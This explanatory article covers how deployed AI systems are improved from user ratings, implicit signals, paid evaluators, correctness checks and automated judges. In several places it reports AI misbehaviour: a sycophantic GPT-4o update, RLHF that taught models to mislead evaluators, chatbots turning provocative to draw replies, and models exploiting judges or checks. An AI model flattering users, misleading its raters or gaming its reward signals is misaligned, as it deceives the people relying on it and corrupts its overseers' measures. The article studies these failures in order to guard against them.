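# Feedback engines: how ratings from users, evaluators and automated judges are combined to improve deployed AI systems

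## What a feedback engine is

A feedback engine collects judgements of a deployed AI system's outputs, combines them into scores and uses the scores to change the system. People and programs then judge the changed system's outputs, and the cycle repeats. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants, customer-support tools and recommender systems all run some version of a feedback engine, often calling it a "data flywheel". The engine includes everything from the thumbs-up button under an answer to the decision to release a new version.

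Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. What it writes depends on billions of numbers called weights. Two common ways to change them are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the system writes its own answers, so it needs no example answers. Each answer receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

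Suppose an online shop has a help assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. It answers 10,000 questions a day, and 8,000 of the answers satisfy the customer. The shop wants to increase that number but can't measure it directly, so it has to estimate it from whatever judgements it can get.

### Once round the cycle

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether she can return headphones she has opened. The assistant answers, and the shop's software logs the question, the answer, the policy pages the assistant looked up and the model version. The shop needs this log because a later judgement is useful only if the shop can match it to the right answer. This matching is harder than it sounds. The NVInfo AI assistant, the subject of *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), stores records of responses in one database and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down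 ratings in another, and a pipeline has to join them.

The customer may then judge the answer by pressing thumbs-down, or indirectly by asking the same thing again in other words. A paid evaluator may read the exchange the next week, and a second language model may grade it that night. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collected judgements from support staff while they answered customers. The staff saw two suggested replies, picked the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which reference documents were relevant, and flagged any that were missing.

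These judgements disagree, cover different answers and come in different units, so the shop needs a rule for combining them into scores. It also needs scores for answers that nobody has judged. The usual solution is a reward model, which is trained on past judgements to predict how an output would be rated. Its predictions then serve as the scores in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used reward models to try to increase how often and how long people chatted with its AI characters. No formula connects a model's weights to whether a user returns, so the team trained reward models, mainly on annotators' choices between replies, and used their scores to improve the chat model.

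A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The share of thumbs-up ratings is also a proxy, and so is satisfaction if the shop wants customers to get the right answer. Developers usually combine several proxies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes the behaviour a model learns in training. OpenAI wrote this after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

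The shop then uses the scores to update the system through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. It can also update parts other than the text-writing model. Airbnb, for example, also retrained the models that find and rank reference documents, and Zhao and colleagues report that the new arrangement cut the time between updates from three months to weeks. If the assistant gave a wrong answer about the headphones because it never had the page on opened goods, adding that page will help more than further training.

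The new version must then pass a release gate, a set of tests before full release. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists standard question sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations and, last, a small A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions themselves.

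Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and measured the result after a week. At the shop, this would mean 7,000 answers per version. If the old version satisfies 80% of customers, and the shop could somehow observe satisfaction after every answer, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. The test could easily miss an improvement to 81%, even though that would mean a hundred more satisfied customers a day.

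Meta has far more traffic. Of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised both the share of users who engaged and the amount they engaged, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Neither number measures whether the replies were true. Engagement may be fairly close to the goal for a product that people use for entertainment, but it is a poor proxy for a help assistant, since a customer who is still typing after twenty minutes probably hasn't got the help she needed.

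### Correct, preferred, or good on a scale

A judgement of correctness depends on a definite fact, such as whether a shop takes back opened headphones. A preference records which of two answers is better. A rating places a single answer on a scale, such as one to five stars. Preferences and ratings can look alike on a form. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" produces a number from 1 to 5, but that number is a preference because it compares two answers.

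Preferences have been the main kind of feedback used to train language models. The main reason, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Ratings are often kept only as side information.

Correctness and ratings can also be converted easily into preferences, by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, or a five-star answer with a two-star one. Preferences can't be converted back because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only the best of those on offer, and every candidate may be wrong. If the shop never takes back opened headphones, and one draft promises a refund within 30 days while the other, more warmly, promises one within 60, both drafts are wrong. An evaluator who has to choose will still pick one, and training will then push the assistant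 towards it.

A milder case occurred at Airbnb, where Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the replies that support staff clearly preferred. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness, the overlap between the documents that the model cited and those that a person cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The team then kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted in their work. Adding this second kind of judgement raised citation correctness to 0.137, above where it had started, but lowered helpfulness to 0.718, losing about two thirds of the earlier gain.

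### Users, evaluators and machines

Judgements of all three kinds can come from users, from evaluators or from software.

- Users judge for nothing, in great numbers and with full knowledge of what they wanted, but they cannot see an error that they have no means of checking.
- Evaluators, the people whom a developer pays and instructs to judge outputs, can look up the policy and apply a written standard cheaply to a small sample, but they miss nearly all of the traffic and have to guess what the user had in mind.
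- Automated judges (language models that grade or compare outputs) and correctness checks (tests with a definite answer) can get through all 10,000 answers overnight, but a check is blind to whatever its test leaves out, and a judge to many of the faults that language models share.

It is easy to underestimate how much of people's time judging takes. The Airbnb staff each judged about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work. At that rate, the pilot's 40 staff would cover 440 of the shop's 10,000 daily answers. Software has no such limit, but neither learned judges nor checks are safe to leave unsupervised. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that learned judges can be biased or uncertain, and that checks can pass outputs that don't meet the real requirement.

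*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares sources of judgement for coding systems by whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's real intent they capture, and how well they resist exploitation by a model training against them. Unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result, do well on scale and fairly well on robustness but capture little of the user's intent. Automated judges capture more, but a model that keeps improving finds ways to exploit them. Expert review falls short only on scale. The team calls users the most faithful source because the intent is theirs.

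That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but much less so for help desk customers, who ask because they do not know the answer.

Still, users do notice things that automated judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. A model revised each reply twice, once with the objection in view and once without, and a stronger model then compared the two revisions. In the cases where only the informed revision fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time when a large model had done the revising, and 54% when a small one had. (The judge could also call a tie, so 50% is not quite the right yardstick.)

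The exact percentages are uncertain, because a model also decided which revisions counted as fixes, and its decisions on these conversations agreed only weakly with human annotation. Agreement was much better on replies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. Even on those replies, the judge failed to pick the repaired version in 45% of the large model's cases, compared with 19% of the small model's. An automated judge seems to be least reliable on the errors that a capable model cannot find by itself, which are also the errors for which the shop most needs customer feedback.

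### A satisfying answer that was wrong

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this and booked his flights. The answer was clear and welcome but false, since the airline's policy page excluded requests made after the journey. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

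The decision mentions no rating, and Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. A feedback engine that day would have had only a log showing that a customer asked a question, got an answer and bought a ticket, which would ordinarily be read as a success. Almost three months later, on 8 February 2023, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and only because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and kept writing.

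Some of the shop's 8,000 satisfied customers will be in the same position. If one in twenty of them had a wrong answer, the shop would be giving out 400 wrong answers a day that count as successes on every measure of satisfaction, and training on satisfaction would reinforce them. Evaluators can make the same mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness.

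### From clicks to live training

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or news that each user sees, used feedback long before chatbots did. A click is a kind of judgement, and services can collect millions of them without asking users for ratings. For years, most services stored these clicks and retrained their models in batches. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 newsletter article, cited a ByteDance paper as a sign that this was changing. ByteDance's recommender kept training while it served users, and periodically copied the new weights into the live service.

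The use of feedback to train language models has a different origin. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs and choose one from each. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robots and programs to score higher on it. OpenAI applied this method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to text in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT in 2022 and then to ChatGPT. Most of the judges were paid evaluators. Meta designed its BlenderBot 3 chatbot, also from 2022, to improve from the public's feedback, though Interconnects could not establish whether the company had ever turned the updates on.

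Some products now routinely train on live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can ship a retrained model every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that this should be normal. In their view, a system that is too limited to master its surroundings but still receives a reward signal after release should never stop learning, because its users, its surroundings and its owners' goals keep changing. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 it let the algorithm that matches drivers to riders update itself from the outcomes of its matches, and it credits the change with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before deploying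 it everywhere.

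## What users tell the system through ratings, edits and replies

A system that trains on live use learns from logs of what its users do. Some of this is explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a written complaint. The rest is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as copying an answer or asking the question again. Nearly every signal of either kind could reflect something other than the user's opinion of the answer.

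### Ratings and written complaints

When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the software stores the vote with the answer, and often with the conversation so far and a reason the user picked from a short menu. Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave its heart-shaped Love reaction to only about 0.1% of messages.

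Users of BlenderBot 3 rated about 4% of its messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). This share was relatively high, perhaps because many visitors had come to a public research demo to try it out. Most of the users who pressed thumbs-down gave "nonsensical" or "off topic" as the reason. Three crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) then judged each message in samples of the rated messages. By majority vote, they called 90% of the liked messages good, but also about half of the disliked ones. Some of the users who disliked those messages may have had reasons that an outsider couldn't see. Others were playing, since about 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot.

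A sincere vote can depend on how an answer appears on the screen as well as on what it says. compar:IA, a French government website, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a question had come up before, the site randomly chose whether to have the model write a fresh answer, which appeared gradually, or to show a stored one all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) identified 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also rated the instant versions less complete and more often incorrect, although the wording was identical. If a shop starts storing its common answers to save money, its ratings could fall just because the answers appear all at once.

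Written complaints are more common than button presses and give more detail about what went wrong. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, in total 13 times as many judgements as the buttons produced. At first it labelled pasted error logs as user anger, so the researchers had to separate the logs from the user's own words. Its labels then matched human labels in 75% of a checked sample.

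A complaint can be sincere but mistaken. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of messages to ChatGPT, quotes a user who wrote "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The friend's mark is weak evidence, and the chatbot may have been right. Thanks and praise are also ambiguous. The study treats messages such as "okay thank you" partly as a social habit that closes an exchange, and users may praise a response because they like being agreed with.

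### What users do with an answer

A user who dislikes an answer may press a regenerate button or type "try again". The log then holds two answers to the same question, and the first could be treated as the worse one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels a message a regeneration request if it asks the chatbot to redo an unsatisfactory output, and a continuation request if it asks the chatbot to go on because the output seems to have been cut off. Applying this rule means guessing why the user asked. One user in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more that were creative, then for "20 more". The paper classifies the last message as a repeated attempt, which would make it a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user could just as well have liked the list and wanted a longer one.

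Rephrasing is also an ambiguous signal. In a search engine, a second query usually means that the first results were poor. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) compares rephrasing in two parts of Adobe Express, a design tool with both an ordinary search of its template gallery and an AI assistant. In August 2026, the rate was 33.1% in the gallery and 44.4% in the assistant's chat. But most chat requests never triggered a search, and Liang and colleagues attribute most of the rephrasing to people adjusting a design they could already see, with requests such as "make it bluer", so the higher rate doesn't show that the assistant failed more often. A shop's customer who asks about returns and then about returns without a receipt may also just have a second question.

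Developers can also log whether the user sends another message, but a customer who leaves may have got what she needed. At Adobe, 59.5% of chat sessions counted as abandoned, including those of people who went on to export their design, because the export was recorded in a separate session. A long conversation can also be a bad sign. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Users may also leave because replies are slow. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

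Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) found in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* that choosing chatbot messages for their likelihood of getting a reply can make them more controversial and less friendly. They trained a classifier on past BlenderBot conversations to predict whether the user would reply to a given message. A chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages at each turn, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get a reply. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Evaluators did not prefer the new messages to the old ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected messages provoked people into answering again.

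They also tried rewarding messages that drew replies of at least 20 words. Evaluators preferred the resulting messages by 12 percentage points, but unfriendly messages again rose to 12.5%. Rewarding messages that drew joyful-sounding replies instead cut controversial messages to 8.5%. The chatbot was small even for 2023, so the exact figures mean little for current models, but any system scored on users' replies has the same incentive.

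When a user keeps a suggested edit, that seems to be better evidence of its quality, because the user has put it to use. A code editor can log whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and whether the lines are still there an hour later. Nam and colleagues note that acceptance rates have proved useful for autocompletion but not for chat, where there is often nothing to accept. Edits can also mislead, since a writer may accept a draft and then rewrite it, or delete a good paragraph because the plan has changed. Airbnb avoided some of this guesswork by asking its support staff why they had or hadn't used a suggested reply.

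Results also depend heavily on how "use" is defined. Liang and colleagues found that 7.6% to 40.5% of Adobe chat sessions included a meaningful action, depending on which actions they counted.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers and tracked their eyes by webcam. With this data added, a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 55% to 64%. Few users would agree to have their eyes filmed, but mouse movements are easy to collect.

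### How a program finds feedback in a conversation

To use the feedback in ordinary messages, a developer first has to find it. A program takes each user message after the first and shows it to a language model, together with the conversation around it. The model decides whether the message reacts to the previous answer and, if so, how. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use five categories:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
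- The user points out an error and corrects it.
- The user points out an error without correcting it.
- The user asks the assistant to check or clarify, as in "Are you sure?"
- The user praises the answer.

The program then attaches the label to the answer the user was reacting to. If a customer writes "No, I said opened headphones", the program labels the preceding answer as an error that the user corrected.

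*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. A manual check suggested that most of the neutral messages were new requests.

To build a training set, Peng and colleagues had a model sort follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another. They discarded most of the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled answers. One of the positive levels, "positive engagement", includes relevant follow-up questions. Counting these as positive is debatable, because unhappy users at Google had the longest conversations.

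Peng and colleagues also had to deal with complaints about correct refusals. When a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request, the user often objects, and the program records the refusal as a bad answer. The researchers used a model to find these cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Developers can't rely on such errors to average out, even when they are rare. In tests where refusing was the right response, the smaller reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when trained with the correction and 28.5% without it. The uncorrected model favoured answering almost everything, so it did better on harmless requests, choosing the helpful answer 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the corrected model.

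The extraction step also misses feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in just over 100 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model detected only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. The researchers found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, compared with 18% in the WildReward sample. Part of the difference arises because about two thirds of their conversations came from an earlier dataset chosen for containing feedback. The rest may come from how each team distinguished reactions from new requests.

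It is also possible to skip the categories. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that scores each word of the earlier answer by how much the user's next message changes its probability:

score of a word = log P(word | question, user's next message, earlier words) − log P(word | question, earlier words)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes a full sentence beginning with "YES", and the user complains that she wanted only one word. Given the complaint, "YES" is still a likely first word, but the rest of the sentence becomes unlikely. Training can therefore discourage the extra words without discouraging "YES", which a single thumbs-down for the whole answer can't do.

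Developers also need permission to keep these conversations. BlenderBot 3's users agreed to terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic keeps Claude conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or down for longer than ordinary ones. The records that the paper analyses include every turn before the rated message.

### Correcting for the users who don't rate

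People who rate answers are not a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* warns that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. This can badly distort the average rating.

In the earlier shop example, the assistant satisfies 8,000 of 10,000 customers a day. If 1% of satisfied customers press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied customers press thumbs-down, the shop receives 80 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. So 44% of its ratings are positive, although 80% of its customers are satisfied.

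Something similar seems to have happened with BlenderBot 3. Slightly under half of its ratings were thumbs-up, but the crowdworkers judged 82.5% of a sample of unrated messages to be good. The comparison is rough because a message that a crowdworker judged good may not have satisfied the user.

If the shop knows how likely each group is to rate, it can undo the distortion by dividing each count by the matching probability:

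- 80 thumbs-up ÷ 0.01 = 8,000 satisfied customers
- 100 thumbs-down ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 dissatisfied customers

Inverse-probability weighting gives each rating a weight of one over the probability that a customer would leave it. Every thumbs-up then stands for 100 customers and every thumbs-down for 20, which restores the true figure of 80%.

The log doesn't contain those probabilities. It has 180 ratings and 9,820 blanks, and a quite different situation could have produced the same numbers. If every customer had a 1.8% chance of rating, satisfied or not, then 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down would mean that only 44% were satisfied. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which situation is the real one, so the shop has to find out about the customers who didn't leave a rating.

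A company can use a random survey to estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers leave ratings. Suppose 10,000 customers each have one conversation with the system in a day, and they leave 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. The company picks 500 of those conversations at random, asks each customer whether the answer helped, and follows up with those who don't respond. If 400 say yes, about 8,000 of the 10,000 customers were satisfied and 2,000 were not. About 1% of the satisfied customers therefore left a thumbs-up, and about 5% of the dissatisfied customers left a thumbs-down. Nearly everyone picked for the survey must respond, or it will have a non-response problem too.

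This calculation is circular on the day of the survey, because the survey has already shown that 80% were satisfied, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Afterwards, though, the shop can apply the probabilities to days without a survey and use them to weight the rated answers in its training data so that complaints don't dominate. Even with exactly the right weights, an estimate from 180 ratings has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points.

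The weights also go out of date. Say the shop redesigns the page, and dissatisfied customers now press thumbs-down 4% of the time instead of 5%. The share of positive ratings rises from 44% to 50%, and the satisfaction estimate from the old weights rises from 80% to 83%, although the answers are no better. A real rise in satisfaction from 80% to 81% would have raised the share of positive ratings only to 46%. Even perfect weights can only show how many customers are satisfied, not how many answers are correct.

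Implicit signals are harder to correct, because many of them have no negative version. A user can copy an answer, but no user action means "I decided not to copy this because it was bad". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the result of two things: the user liked the answer, and the user was in a situation where she would copy an answer she liked. If these have probabilities *p* and *t*, the chance of a copy is *p* × *t*. When no copy happens, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

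*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being liked. If it gives a fact that half of satisfied users would copy, a missing copy lowers that chance to 67%. If it is small talk, which perhaps 2% would copy, the chance stays at about 80%. Treating both uncopied answers as failures would teach the reward model that small talk is bad. Wang and colleagues instead train one model to estimate the chance that an answer is liked (*p*) and another to estimate the chance that a satisfied user copies it (*t*), then count each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked.

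This gives a provably unbiased result if the estimated probabilities are right, which is a demanding condition. An answer with *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.5 gets copied 40% of the time, and so does one with *p* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.8, so copy records can't distinguish the two without further assumptions. The experiments used datasets with known ratings and simulated which users would act, so they don't settle whether the method works on real logs.

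### Does this feedback make models better?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly and got mixed results. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one based on the old answer and the complaint, and the other based only on the original question. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of replacements, separately for two sources of conversations, which gave four comparisons.

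On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, using the complaints raised the score in three of the four comparisons, by at most about half a point on a ten-point scale. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered the score in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are well specified, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely.

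They also found that some praise came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would reinforce the answers that broke the rules.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the automated judges are at fault. In their experiment with revised answers, showing the models the user's objection raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Yet the judge often failed to prefer the informed revision, even when only that revision had fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks. If GPT-4 has the same weakness, some of the harm they measured may not be real.

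On the real conversations, an objection counted as "resolved" if a second model judged that the revision had done what the objection asked. This favored the one revision of the two that was written with the objection available, and that revision would get credit even for following a mistaken objection. When a person checked 63 of these judgments, agreement with the model was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This makes the gains of 19 and 27 percentage points hard to trust as measures of better answers.

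The evidence is firmer for answers that the researchers damaged on purpose, so that they knew what the error was. For these answers, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. In a smaller test, even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong added about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. But a model that knew the error wrote this feedback, so it was always justified, unlike feedback from real users.

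Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered their real conversations, keeping only the 48% of objections that a model judged would apply to anyone asking the same question. This may explain part of the disagreement. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the objection is useful to that person, but it shouldn't make every future pasta recipe vegan. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of objection before training, so their models may have learned many personal wishes as general rules.

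Neither study shows that filtered feedback improves a model through training, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers. WildReward comes closer, because Peng and colleagues used their reward model to rank a small Llama model's own answers during training. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, compared with 86.7% when a conventional reward model ranked the answers. These problems have definite answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the gain. The advantage over the conventional reward model is small, but WildReward needed no paid preference labels. For a team with many conversations and little money for evaluators, that may justify using it, provided someone checks the complaints about refusals first.

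## Human evaluators, correctness checks and automated judges

To find out how many answers are correct, not just how many customers are satisfied, the shop can pay people to check the answers, write programs that test them, or have a second language model grade them.

### How an evaluator judges an answer

First, the shop has to choose which answers to check. Suppose it picks 200 of a week's 70,000 answers at random, and evaluators find that 180 are correct. The estimated share of correct answers is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Checking 200 answers that customers had complained about would teach the shop a lot about its mistakes, but not how common they are.

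The evaluators also need written guidelines to settle questions such as whether an answer is correct if it gives the right refund period but leaves out the $5 return fee. Lambert describes guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. They never cover everything, so teams often practise first. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators each scored the same five voice-assistant sessions alone, then met to discuss their disagreements before rating the full set of 209 sessions. Each rated the full set in a different random order, so they wouldn't all tire at the same point, and none of them saw the automated judge's scores.

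The evaluator may compare two answers or rate one on a scale. One drawback of scales is that some people rate more strictly than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 five-point questions, with four to eight ratings per conversation. To catch careless workers, they added attention checks and an incoherent conversation that deserved low marks. The raw ratings showed no agreement on 17 of the 18 questions, mostly because the workers differed in strictness. After the researchers adjusted for this, the workers tended to rank the conversations similarly. Comparing two answers avoids most of this problem because a strict evaluator is strict about both.

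Collecting several labels per item also improves reliability. Müller and colleagues measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that ratings differ only because the conversations differ. For accuracy, a single rating scored 0.30, and an average of about five scored 0.69. A developer can save money by starting with a few labels per item and adding more only where they conflict. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports that three workers labeled each item and only 8% of items needed extra labels.

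Collecting more ratings won't settle a disagreement among evaluators about the grading standard itself. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The first gave minimal credit because the answer left out the decisive legal provision, while the second accepted the reasoning as implicit. Their average, 5.3, represents neither view. Three automated judges gave the answer between 5.5 and 6, but their agreement doesn't show which examiner was right.

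### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. But two raters who never read the answers would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an automated judge with people who graded the same answers to legal questions:

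| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. If both sides had handed out labels at random, at the same overall rates, they would both have said "correct" 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the time and both "incorrect" 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 55.3%, and

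κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

Raters agree more often by chance when nearly all the answers deserve the same label. If two raters each marked a random 94% of answers as correct, they would agree 88.7% of the time, so an agreement of 88.3% would be no better than chance. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliable ratings for a shop whose assistant is usually right.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Nearly all the disagreements in the table are answers that people accepted and the judge rejected, for instance because they were true but underspecified. Anyone who used this judge to estimate the system's accuracy would report 62% instead of 72%.

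### Reading a finished conversation or judging while chatting

An evaluator can read a stored conversation or hold one herself. When she holds one herself, she writes a message and picks one of two candidate replies, and the conversation continues from her choice. She knows what she wanted, and she notices when the assistant misunderstands a follow-up question. But she may prefer the reply that agrees with her. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since this could encourage sycophancy.

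An outside reader is harder to flatter and has time to look up the policy, but has to guess how the conversation felt. Müller and colleagues used outside readers, and even their averaged ratings had low reliability for rapport (0.47) and humanness (0.41). Their ratings of satisfaction, trust, accuracy and usefulness also tended to move together, as if each reader had formed one overall impression and used it for every rating. The conversations were between two people, so the results may differ for chatbots. For a help assistant, where accuracy matters more than rapport, having outside readers rate finished conversations seems the better choice.

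Neither kind of evaluator normally knows what happened after the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected second ratings from users for 71 of 182 conversations. Some users changed their minds after running the code, trying the advice or checking a claim. The shop could similarly wait two weeks and then give evaluators the order record with the conversation, so they can see whether the promised refund arrived.

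### Correctness checks

Someone has to write each correctness check, but running it takes almost no effort. However, the check may test something narrower than what the developer cares about.

Suppose a coding assistant writes a function that calculates the last day a customer can send back a purchase. A unit test gives the function a purchase date of 1 March and checks that the result is 31 March. If the function passes, it works for that date, but it may still fail in a leap year. A function that gives "31 March" for every purchase would also pass.

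For questions in ordinary language, a program can compare the answer with a stored reference answer. If the reference is "Opened headphones cannot be returned", an exact comparison rejects "No, not once you've broken the seal". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that exact matching misses many correct answers from language models. A looser test that searches for the words "cannot be returned" would accept "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 30 days", which wrongly implies that they can be returned within 30 days.

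A database look-up compares the answer with a record. It can confirm that a delivery date matches the order system, or that the assistant entered the refund it promised. It can't catch an error in the record, and it will pass a correct delivery date even if the customer asked about something else.

Proof checkers, such as Lean, are the strictest of these tools. They verify that every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. However, somebody first has to translate the problem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

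Some instructions are also easy to check. One of Lambert's examples is to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A program can check the first letters, but that doesn't measure the poem's quality, so "Goldfish. Goldfish. Goldfish." would pass.

### How an automated judge works

Many of the shop's answers have no such test, and this is where developers use automated judges. A typical comparison of two answers has five steps:

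1. A program builds a prompt from the customer's question, the two answers and any evidence, such as the policy page.
2. It adds a rubric, which lists the criteria and explains how to apply them.
3. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, such as A, B or C for a tie.
4. The program repeats the request with the two answers in the opposite order.
5. It combines the two verdicts and stores the result.

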